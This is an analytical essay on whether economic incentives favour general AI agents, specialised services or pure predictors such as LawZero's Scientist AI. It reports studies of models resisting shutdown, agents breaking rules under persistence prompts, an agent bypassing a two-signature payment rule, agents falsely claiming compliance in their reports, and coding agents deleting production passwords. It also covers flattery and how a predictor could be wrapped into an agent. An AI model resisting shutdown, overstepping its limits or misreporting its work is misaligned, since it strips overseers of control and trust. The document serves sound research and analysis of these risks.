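The company cannot write down everything in the right-hand column beforehand. For example, it may not have said whether refurbished laptops are acceptable. Hadfield and Koh compare this to contracts between firms, which never cover every case. The company wants the agent to settle small gaps, like the colour of the cases, and ask about expensive ones. Such an agent is harder to build than one that always asks or never asks.

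The button shows most clearly where the company's interest differs from a maximiser's. Say there is a 2% chance that the company cancels its plans and presses stop. If nobody presses it, the agent has a 95% chance of delivering on time. A working button lowers the overall chance to 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%. An agent that cares only about on-time delivery would therefore disable the button to gain 1.9 percentage points. But if a cancelled order arrives anyway, the company has to resell 200 laptops at a loss of perhaps $60,000. The working button is therefore worth about 2% of $60,000, or $1,200 per order, to the company.

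*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a more general result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley assumes an agent that has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about the consequences of tampering with a shutdown button but not about the tampering itself. If this agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. This conclusion doesn't apply if the company buys an agent that does care about tampering itself. Thorstad similarly argues that self-preservation may help with one goal while conflicting with others, such as respecting what people want.

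He also argues that proposed technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. In the laptop example, the company would accept a solution that cost it less than $1,200 per order, but would refuse a costlier one unless somebody required it.

The best-known test of whether models resist shutdown gives mixed evidence. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later removed the behaviour in three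 models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown.

A drive to finish the assigned task explains this behavior at least as well as a wish to survive does. A buyer would still regard it as a defect, because pressing stop should work however the earlier instructions were worded.

### When persistence turns into overreach

If persistence and overreach were separate features, developers could sell one without the other. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely they are connected. Twelve open models carried out office work in seven simulated organisations. In each of 97 scenarios, the model could finish the job only by breaking a rule, for instance by releasing a payment that lacked an approval. The researchers ran each task normally and in a persistent version, which told the model to continue until it had finished and sent it back to work up to six times if it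 stopped early.

| Where the model could find the rule | Broke it in normal runs | Broke it in persistent runs |
|---|---|---|
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| The user's own instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Persistence increased violations, but where the rule appeared mattered much more. The models had usually noticed the rule. The researchers had an AI judge examine 98 persistent violations of document rules, and in 87 of them the model had written the rule down in its reasoning. The models usually justified breaking the rule by citing the user's goal.

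One task closely resembles the laptop example. A research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. Google's Gemma 4 12B tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, failed, and stopped. After two messages telling it to go back to work, it released the payment through a procedure meant for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. When the user had stated the two-signature rule directly, the model refused to pay even after six such messages.

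The rates are much higher than a firm should expect in ordinary work, because Lee and colleagues designed every task so that keeping the rule meant falling short of the goal, and the model could not ask anyone for approval. They also used prompts to make models persist and did not test models trained to persist. Still, their results show that buyers have a choice, since violation rates in persistent runs with document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

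*Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes how a model can reason its way into breaking a rule. An AI travel agent had to get its user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, then tried alternatives. When those failed too, it treated the ban as negotiable and decided to book a flight "as an exception". Longer assignments give an agent more chances to reach a dead end like this, but one illustrative case doesn't show how often this happens.

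Performance targets can have a similar effect. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), twelve models worked towards targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety limits. They broke the limits in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, depending on the model, and most did so at least a quarter of the time. Some later judged their own actions unethical.

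Agents also overreach when they could easily finish the job properly. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests in 500 scenarios and recorded about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder, and several agents also deleted the only copy of some production passwords. In a matched set of scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never exceeded its assignment when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it did in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement.

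The product around the model strongly affected how often the agent overreached. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model inside it. Three products that are more permissive did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. A buyer can therefore greatly reduce overreach without waiting for a better model, but has to give up some of the time the agent would have saved.

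More capable models are not necessarily worse at staying within their assignments. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell and Harley (2026) gave security-testing agents 30 tasks that they could complete only by attacking systems outside their stated scope. Claude Opus 4.8 was 10 percentage points better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at completing the tasks when there was no limit, and 35.6 points better at respecting the limit when there was one. Two models from one company can't establish a trend, but this is the pattern Grace would expect if buyers reward agents for staying within their assignments.

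### What training adds

Developers have commercial reasons to train persistence into models as well as prompt for it, because buyers don't want to pay for an agent that stops before the work is finished. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares a model trained for long computing tasks with an ordinary model of the same size, each with 12 hours to work. On a task that involved combining several views of a three-dimensional scene, the ordinary model stopped after 12.1 minutes, less than 2% of its time, with the work unfinished. It had scored well on a test it had written itself, but the test didn't check for surfaces visible only from other angles.

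The same persistence can cause trouble when an agent has no legitimate way to finish a task. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of its 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which agents trained to persist increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve.

A different worry is that rewarding a model for correct results makes it more inclined to seek power in general. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They gave sixteen of these copies the same 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying themselves and deceiving people. Another model judged whether each answer expressed that kind of reasoning.

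| Stage of training | Share of answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from worked examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on correct results | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of training on correct results | 11.8% |

Much of the early rise came before the model had received any reward for correct results. The peak at step 200 may also be partly chance, because the share was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, and each prompt accounts for 1.3 percentage points. A second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The later decline is better supported, and the share also fell in preliminary results from a larger version, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

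This is limited evidence against the idea that training for results steadily makes a model more power-seeking. The model was learning to solve problems with checkable answers, not to run a project for weeks, and the prompts tested what it wrote rather than what it would do with real tools.

### How far incentives carry the strong claim

Grace's objection weakens the strong claim less than it first appears to, because Carlsmith's definition of an APS system does not require a utility function or a goal that outlasts the task. An agent that planned a company's strategy better than the best executives, and understood what power would bring the company, would count even if it always stopped when told to. Buyers have good reasons to want such an agent if it can be made reliable. Incentives therefore substantially support the claim that firms would build capable, strategically aware planners, though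 the doubts about cost and usefulness that apply to Carlsmith's second premise apply here too.

Economic incentives give much less support to the further claim that these planners would seek power against their buyers' wishes. A company gains nothing when its purchasing agent disables the shutdown button, and will pay to prevent it. Anyone making this claim has to show that developers would fail to remove such behaviour or that buyers would fail to notice it.

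Buyers could quite plausibly fail to notice. Suppose a more persistent purchasing agent completes 50 extra orders a year, saving $40 of staff time on each, but also makes two unauthorised payments that cost $3,000 each. The company saves $2,000 and loses $6,000, so it should reject the agent. If it finds only one in ten of those payments, the loss it sees averages $600, and the agent appears to save $1,400. Lee and colleagues found that agents' own reports would not correct this. In a sample of 20 violations that Gemma 4 26B committed only when made persistent, 12 of the final reports included a claim that it had followed the rules.

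Buyers may also want behaviour that harms others. A company has a strong reason to stop its agent from overspending, but less reason to stop it from misleading a supplier if the lie gets a lower price. An agent trained to gain advantages over outsiders while deferring to its owner would satisfy buyers, but its developers would then be relying on it to keep deferring in situations nobody had tested.

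Finally, a system might make itself more like a maximiser, whatever its buyer wanted, by removing inconsistencies from its preferences. Grace argues that such repairs need not make the preferences more coherent. An agent has circular preferences if it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. She grants that most repairs probably do better. One critic of her post argued that a superintelligent system could make many repairs quickly and would stop only when it saw nothing left to fix, by which point its preferences would be coherent. The profits from selling agents are little evidence about who is right, because the disagreement is about what very capable systems would do to themselves.

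## Whether collections of specialised services can compete

A firm can buy AI services instead of a general agent only if the services together can do the same work. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that they could, and that they would probably arrive first.

### From automated research to services for everything

Drexler proposed a model called *comprehensive AI services* as an alternative to a common picture of advanced AI, in which one agent rewrites its own program until it outdoes people at everything. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with a limited amount of time and computing. It may use extensive knowledge of the world and still stop when it has finished the translation.

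The model begins with how researchers build AI. They pick a problem, choose a range of designs to consider, define a measure of success, search for a design that scores well, and test the result. Developers can automate these tasks one by one with separate tools. Better tools then help people build better tools, so progress can keep accelerating without any single system improving itself.

The same tools can serve customers. Some would interpret a request and ask about anything unclear, while others would design, build and test a system to meet it. Once these tools work well, customers can order a new service when no existing one meets their needs. The collection can then take on any task, which is why Drexler calls it comprehensive. Customers can also order agents, for example to drive a car, but these agents are products of the development process and don't run it.

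Something also has to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests representing every task and every service as a long list of numbers, or vector, so that related ones lie close together. One common measure of how close a task *q* is to a service *k* is

cosine similarity = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and is usually near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The system picks the service with the highest score. He cites a method that finds the hundred nearest of more than ten million vectors within milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a service that builds services, which is slower and dearer the first time.

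Drexler's argument about timing bears most directly on the economic claim. An agent that could make itself superhuman would first have to be good at building AI. Developers would have systems with that skill before the superhuman agent, and could use them to improve the services they already sold. By the time anyone could build the general agent, services would already do its work, so few buyers would have a reason to pay for it. Drexler still expects somebody to build one unless others prevent it, because many people want to see it done.

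However, Drexler is arguing against agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. An APS system doesn't have to do either, so one of the services he describes could still be an APS system.

### Reasons to specialise

Drexler expects AI to specialise for much the same reasons that companies do. A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, finance and customer relations, but little of what its chemists know would help its accountants, so different people can learn these subjects at the same time. He also describes a translation system with thousands of small networks and a component that selected a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the networks came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning those features. This is weaker evidence for separate services, because all the specialists were parts of one system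 and the customer still got a single product.

He also thinks competition will keep services focused. A developer who trains a translator for speed and quality will tend to remove any activity that doesn't help it translate, so its components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is convincing for translation, where planning beyond the text is wasted effort, but less convincing for a service that manages a supply chain, whose job is to plan months ahead.

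Carlsmith gives several reasons why an automated economy might contain few APS systems. Specialised systems may have less need for strategic planning, and developers can optimise each one harder for its purpose. The torch and camera in a phone, for instance, are worse than the best separate torches and cameras. Buyers may also avoid systems that plan because of the danger, or because such systems might deserve moral concern. He adds that AI in 2021 mostly lacked either planning or strategic awareness. This may indicate what is profitable, or only what developers could build at the time.

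The phone is also an example of why general-purpose products sell, since most people would rather carry one device than four. Carlsmith mentions that a factory with flexible robots doesn't have to replace them whenever it changes its product. Similarly, one assistant who handles email, travel and appointments is easier to work with than three who have to keep each other informed.

### Ngo's dilemma

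In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agrees with the services model that services will probably replace people at most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly all of them. But he objects that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, and that weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

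Weak services are hard to combine because many jobs can't easily be divided. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of the services model in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could understand the idea and hand it to another that writes the essay. He accepts that a capable system may have specialised parts, as a brain does, but he thinks developers would lose a lot of performance by insisting that people choose each part's role, or even understand what passes between the parts. Drexler's case for safety depends on people knowing what each service is for.

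Many jobs also use the same mental abilities, so it may be cheaper to build those abilities once, in one system. If that system could learn a new task as quickly as a person does, a buyer wouldn't have to wait for someone to develop a new service.

A collection of narrow services needs an overseer to decide which of them to use on an unfamiliar job, and the danger from powerful services is clearest for this overseer. It needs a broad understanding of the world and has to follow complicated plans to the end. If it pursues goals of its own, it can use all the other services to achieve them. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that developers could divide the overseer into bounded services too. Ngo and Drexler would then disagree again about whether the divided version could compete.

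Ngo also expects firms to remove people from these systems. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy an AI recommends, the company has no reason to keep the executive and might give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous but sees less pressure to do it, because strategic decisions usually allow time for thought, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people a list of excellent options.

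Finally, Ngo expects general AI to pursue open-ended goals because humans, the only general intelligence we know, evolved to do so. This argument seems weaker than his others, because evolution favoured whatever reproduced, while developers favour whatever sells or impresses other researchers, which could just as well be a service.

### End-to-end training and foundation models

Rohin Shah raised a related doubt in a LessWrong summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*. Developers can assemble a system from separately designed parts, or they can train one system *end to end*, from raw input to final result. Shah thinks deep learning has shown that end-to-end training wins wherever it is possible. It had already done so in computer vision and language, and robotics seemed to be going the same way.

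He still expected services to come first, because assembled systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought that once somebody could build a single general agent, it would outperform the services at most tasks and take their market.

How long specialised services would keep the market depends on how much harder a general agent is to build. Shah suggested that it might be much harder, since the training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over limited periods and it was unclear how to get a long-term planner from them. Wei Dai, commenting on the summary, asked why the breakthrough needed for a long-term planner should come later than those needed for comprehensive services. He also doubted that the gap would be long, since anyone could try to assemble an agent from the services as soon as they existed.

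In his report, Drexler replies to the argument from end-to-end training. Such training needs a measure of success, and he couldn't see what that would be for one system that had to drive, hold conversations and do AI research. He also thought separate training would teach some things better. A system trained only on roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, but one that learns about children from playgrounds will see it often, and a driving system could use what that system has learned.

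Developers soon found that they could measure success across a very wide range of subjects by how well a system predicts text. They now train a large *foundation model* to predict text and adapt it to many tasks. The report, published in early 2019, did not foresee this. The example of the ball now favours general models, because a model with broad training is more likely to have learned about both roads and playgrounds.

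Foundation models also change the costs. Suppose it costs *S* to train a separate system for one task, *G* to train a foundation model, and *A* to adapt that model to one task. Separate systems for *n* tasks cost *nS*, while adapted ones cost *G* + *nA*, so the foundation model is cheaper once

*n* > *G* / (*S* − *A*)

If *S* is $50 million, *G* is $1 billion and *A* is $5 million (all invented figures), the foundation model becomes cheaper at the 23rd task. Each further task costs a tenth of what a separate system would.

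Automation may spread less gradually than the services model suggests, because most of the spending comes before the first task is automated, and many tasks then become cheap to automate at about the same time. Developers can also build agents on the same AI model as the services, so services have less time to become established before agents arrive.

A foundation model doesn't have to become a general agent, though. A company can adapt one to translate contracts and sell only that. It also has a reason to shrink the model, since large general models cost more to run. But services that share a foundation model may also share its flaws. Drexler wanted independent systems to propose, criticise and test each other's work, and a checker built on the same model as the system it checks is less likely to notice that system's mistakes.

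### A chief executive in four parts

Carlsmith describes how a set of services might do a chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. A second proposes plans that the first predicts will earn a lot. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into sub-tasks for other systems.

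Suppose they consider these three plans:

| Plan | Predicted extra earnings | Predicted chance that the judges approve |
|---|---|---|
| Raise prices | $20 million | 97% |
| Buy the only supplier and cut off rivals | $90 million | 30% |
| Build a second factory | $50 million | 95% |

If the company requires a 90% chance of approval, the factory is the best plan left.

None of the four systems needs to be an agentic planner. The first uses a model of the world to forecast outcomes but has no objective. The second writes plans on request, which Carlsmith doesn't count as agentic planning by itself. The third only predicts an opinion, and the fourth divides up a plan that it didn't choose. If the first three send their results to the board, the company has a tool, and the directors decide whether to build anything.

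The combination clearly becomes an agentic planner when the winning plan goes straight to the fourth system and the systems below it start borrowing money and hiring builders. It then carries out its plans in pursuit of earnings instead of only proposing them. Carlsmith notes that the company would have connected the parts deliberately, for this purpose.

It would be an APS system if it also planned better than the best executives and its predictions covered the effects of gaining power, which they might well have to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the board will cancel the factory halfway, in which case the company earns nothing extra. The plan is then worth $45 million on average. If the company first spent $1 million changing its rules so that the board couldn't cancel, the plan would be worth $49 million. The second system would therefore rank the version that weakens the board higher,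 although nobody gave any of the systems a goal of avoiding control. The company would have to rely on the third system to reject that version, and the judges whose opinions the third system predicts might see only a routine change to the rules.

Requiring the directors to approve each plan before it reaches the fourth system would prevent this if they understood what they were approving. Wei Dai worried that someone in a hurry to build an agent would remove the part of a planning service that makes its plans readable and send the plans directly to machines. Drexler acknowledges that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like agents without anyone intending it. Premise 2 could therefore be true even if services won the whole market, because firms would have strong incentives to connect them.

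### Narrow systems in practice

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known success of a narrow system. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it won the field's main contest by a wide margin, and two of its developers later shared a Nobel Prize. The task suits a specialised system unusually well, because biologists had spent decades collecting the structures AlphaFold learned from, and they can check its predictions by experiment. But choosing which protein to study is outside its task. A general agent that does drug research can use AlphaFold as a tool, so AlphaFold's success is compatible with strong demand for agents.

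Translation, Drexler's main example of a safe service, has moved away from specialised systems. By 2024, general language models ranked above dedicated translation systems for many language pairs in the field's main annual contest. Customers can still buy only a translation, but the system that produces it is no longer specialised.

Specialised models may do better inside agents. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent mostly uses its language model for narrow, repetitive steps, such as calling a piece of software in a fixed format. A small model trained on that format can do this reliably. They estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. *Exstill*, a 2026 chip-design paper, reports Belcak and colleagues' estimate that small models could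 handle 40–70% of the large-model calls in three open agent frameworks. If every call had cost the same and the small model cost a twentieth as much, the bill would fall by 38–67%. *Exstill* also cites a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to choose among more than ten thousand software tools and did this better than a model with 402 billion.

Belcak and colleagues work at NVIDIA, which sells chips for running AI models, and several of their examples are NVIDIA products. They say the views are their own. NVIDIA can profit from both large and small models, so it probably has more interest in the growth of agents generally than in the size of the models.

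Their proposal would make agents cheaper, which strengthens the incentive to use them. In one design, a language model directs the work and could call smaller models as tools. In another, ordinary code directs the work and uses models only for particular steps. The second design is closer to the services model because people decide the steps in advance, but it can only do jobs they foresaw. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 survey, recommends small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases, including complex reasoning and safety-critical judgement. Those cases are the closest to the strategic planning in the strong claim.

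### The price of an answer and the cost of an error

Specialised systems can be much cheaper when the task is narrow and the volume is high. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) compares models that predict how students will perform. Making 40 predictions a year for each of 100,000 students costs less than $2 with specialised models and between $1,230 and $24,741 with general language models, which were also less accurate. The general models were small or cheap ones, so the best might predict better, though probably at a higher price. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) finds that models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters can rival leading general models at identifying relationships described in a text, but only the small models had been trained for the task.

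The price of an answer matters much less when mistakes are expensive. *From Small to Large* (2026) tests models of different sizes on medical questions. One model scored 86.8%, only 1.5 percentage points below the best, at a seventh of the price. The cheaper model costs about 27 cents per thousand questions, so for the same thousand questions the best model costs only about $1.60 more and gets 15 more right. The best model is worth buying if avoiding an error is worth more than about 11 cents.

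*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) argues for a small medical model partly on cost. Processing 10,000 cases costs $72 with the small model, compared with $110 and $128 with two general models. The largest saving is therefore $56, less than the cost of a single avoidable misdiagnosis. The small model has to be about as accurate as the general ones, or offer something else a hospital needs, such as letting it keep patients' records on its own computers.

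*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) includes the cost of human work in its comparison. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a lower expected total cost than the cheaper open model Llama 3.3 because it was more accurate and left less work for people. Both are general models, but the same calculation applies to a specialised service that saves money on computing but makes more mistakes.

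A company that wants a system to plan its strategy would care even less about computing costs. If one system's plan for the $50 million factory were 1% better than another's, the difference would be worth $500,000. Specialised services would have to plan at least as well as a general agent to win that work, and none of these comparisons tests whether they can.

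## Whether systems that only predict can compete

A board choosing a strategy could also consult a system that only predicts, and make the choice itself. The best-developed proposal for such a system is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a safer path than building ever more capable agents.

### Explanations and probabilities

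Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Training rewards good explanations of the data and does not reward pleasing a user or finishing a task.

Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will need major repairs within ten years. The system gives a 70% weight to the theory that the bridge is wearing normally, which implies a 5% chance of repairs. It gives the other 30% to the theory that the steel came from a faulty batch, which implies a 40% chance. Its answer is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%, or 15.5%. A system that used only the most probable theory would answer 5%. The engineer can also ask for the theories and challenge them.

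Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for their system. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and design experiments. It could also be a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to do harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Finally, it could help researchers build more intelligent AI, which Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents.

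### Goals that nobody specified

An ordinary language model can already answer the engineer's question without acting on the answer. Bengio wants a different kind of system because he thinks ordinary training can produce goals the developer never chose. He set out this view in September 2026, after several incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

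Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces these behaviours to the two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, so it also picks up patterns of self-preservation and control. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward correct reasoning, completed tasks and answers that human raters like. This leads to flattery, because raters often prefer text that tells them what they want to hear. Bengio thinks self-preservation can arise even if developers never reward it directly, since a system that stays in operation can achieve more of almost any goal. He expects agents with overlapping goals to cooperate for similar reasons.

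He calls these explanations hypotheses, and some evidence fits them poorly. In the small model that Alparslan and colleagues studied, answers expressing power-seeking had become rarer by the end of training on correct results.

LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded in June 2025, has since worked out how a predictor might avoid such goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *implicit agency* for goal-directed behaviour that the designers didn't specify and may not be able to detect in a system's answers. The paper's design tries to prevent this behaviour by changing both the data and the training.

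### Claims and facts

The change to the data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Suppose a seller claims on its website that a battery lasts ten years. A language model learns to produce sentences like this. The LawZero predictor would instead receive a record that the seller made this claim on a certain date, and would have to estimate the probability that the battery really lasts ten years. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

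Some invented numbers show how this works. Before the predictor reads the website, it puts the chance that the battery lasts ten years at 30%. Sellers make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The probability given the claim is then

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

If an independent laboratory then makes the same claim, and such laboratories do so 80% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the probability that the claim is true rises to 91%. The predictor uses both sources as evidence without imitating a salesman.

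When the data contain a claim, the predictor must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it. This is meant to teach the predictor what "X is true" means, even in subjects like politics, where almost all the data are things people have said. But the predictor could learn to treat "X is true" as "informed people would say X", and it would then repeat those people's mistakes when asked for facts. Bengio and colleagues argue that training should favour the intended meaning because a single fact explains many scattered claims more simply. They treat this as an assumption that researchers need to test.

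### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The change to the training is called *consequence invariance*. Training may reward a predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after someone uses its answers.

Suppose a trusted system announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A developer who later rewarded the system for its accuracy would be rewarding it for helping to bring the bank down. In LawZero's design, the failure could enter the data for a later predictor as an ordinary event, but it could not affect the training of the predictor that made the forecast. Developers also could not choose between saved versions of a predictor by checking which one's forecasts came true after release.

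The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers. If it announces 5%, customers may stay calm and 5% will be about right, but if it announces 90%, that may also prove right. Separate code then chooses which number to release, using a rule that people can read, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

A formal version requires training to treat equally likely futures alike. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the forecasts influence its direction. A predictor that fully met the condition could not push the point towards position 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat position −5 the same way. It could still push the point towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the condition rules out many kinds of steering but not all.

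### The conditions of the safety result

The paper's central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

A predictor is dangerous here if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor compared with releasing no answers. If the predictors that could exist before training are grouped by similar scores on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

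The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that *C* has a limit. Its usefulness depends on whether *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that wrongly approves 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this estimate does, and that is probably the weakest point in the case for a small *R*. Mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million had a flaw that made it underestimate this harm everywhere, *R* would be at least one in a million, however many mistakes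 the harm required.

They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training is aimed at harm. This seems reasonable, but training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards. Testers could refute a claimed value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but finding none would not prove the claim.

The theorem does not guarantee that a guardrail based on perfectly honest probabilities would keep the total risk low, because many releases that are acceptable one at a time could add up to serious harm. It also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build on top of a predictor.

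### Progress and money

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it lists requirements for the system that labels claims and facts but doesn't give a finished method. LawZero appears not to have published test scores for a trained Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Agents are already on sale, so Scientist AI is too late to be first for much of today's work, but it could still be ready before AI planners that outperform the best people.

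LawZero started with about $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant, or $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Even the higher figure for LawZero's starting budget is less than half the cost of training that one model, which is now several generations old. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing for training and evaluating core parts of the system.

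Bengio doesn't expect to match the leading companies with this money. TRT World reports that he wants to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. He thinks the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it checks, so a small demonstration won't be enough.

Full-scale training would also be expensive because the predictor can learn only from data that separate claims from facts. Developers therefore could not start from an existing language model, which has already learned from ordinary text. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining such a model as an experiment, but the retrained model would not meet the conditions of their safety argument.

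A company with enough money could decide to build a predictor. But in a January 2026 interview, Bengio acknowledged that most of the leading companies were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make immediate profits and cut costs (Infobae, *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución*, 2026).

### Jobs a predictor could win

Systems that only predict are most likely to compete where customers want to buy probabilities. If an insurer puts the yearly chance of losing a $300,000 house at 1% when it is 2%, it charges about $3,000 a year too little. The insurer would pay well for better estimates, and an agent's freedom to act would not improve them.

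| Job | What a predictor supplies | What remains for people or other software |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Probabilities of sales, storms or defaults | Deciding how much to order, insure or lend |
| Diagnosis | Probabilities of each illness and the likely effect of each test | Examining and treating the patient |
| Hypothesis generation | Possible explanations and informative experiments | Running the experiments |
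| Checking agents | The probability that an action does harm | Setting the limit and handling blocked actions |
| Purchasing | Likely prices and delivery dates | Negotiating, ordering and paying |
| Software repair | The likely cause of a fault | Changing and testing the code |

Agents have a clear advantage in the last two rows, where the customer pays for the remaining work. In the first three, a predictor competes mainly with ordinary language models that already give forecasts and diagnoses. It could win if its probabilities were more reliable, but that is still untested. It may also lose customers who enjoy flattery.

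In science, whether systems that only predict can compete depends on how long a test takes. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check candidates at almost no cost as soon as it has generated them. Suppose a laboratory test takes 90 days and a scientist needs one day to choose the next one. Removing the scientist would shorten the cycle by only about 1%, so a system that predicts while a person chooses the tests would be only slightly slower.

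If a robotic laboratory cut the test to one day, removing the scientist would double the speed. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that some researchers are already building to design experiments, run them and use the results to plan more. People often call these systems "AI scientists", but they are close to the opposite of Bengio's proposal. In mathematics, a person doesn't have time to approve each of a million attempts, but ordinary code could run the loop without being able to affect anything outside the computer.

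Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a predictor's probabilities can be used to design experiments without agents trained by reinforcement learning. That covers deciding what to test, which is much of a scientist's intellectual work, but a person or machine still has to run the test.

LawZero plans to use its predictor first to check agents, and in that role the predictor has a market only if people use agents. In the earlier break-even example, an agent was worth using if an error cost less than $1,750. Suppose a guardrail prevents half of the agent's extra errors and, because it is as capable as the agent, adds $5 per task in running costs. The gain per task falls from $35 to $30, but extra errors fall to 1 in 100 tasks, so the agent is worth using if an error costs less than $3,000. A successful guardrail would therefore make agents safer and also lead people to give them more work.

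### A short program around a predictor

The strongest objection to relying on predictors is that anyone can turn a good one into an agent. A short program asks the predictor for the chance of reaching a goal *G* after each possible action *a*, given everything that has happened so far, *h*. It then carries out

*a*\* = the action with the highest *Q*(*G* | *h*, do *a*)

where *Q* is the predictor's estimate and "do *a*" means that the program takes the action. The program adds the result to *h* and asks again. Bengio and colleagues described this conversion themselves in 2025, warning that someone could ask Scientist AI how to achieve a goal and keep feeding it the results of each action.

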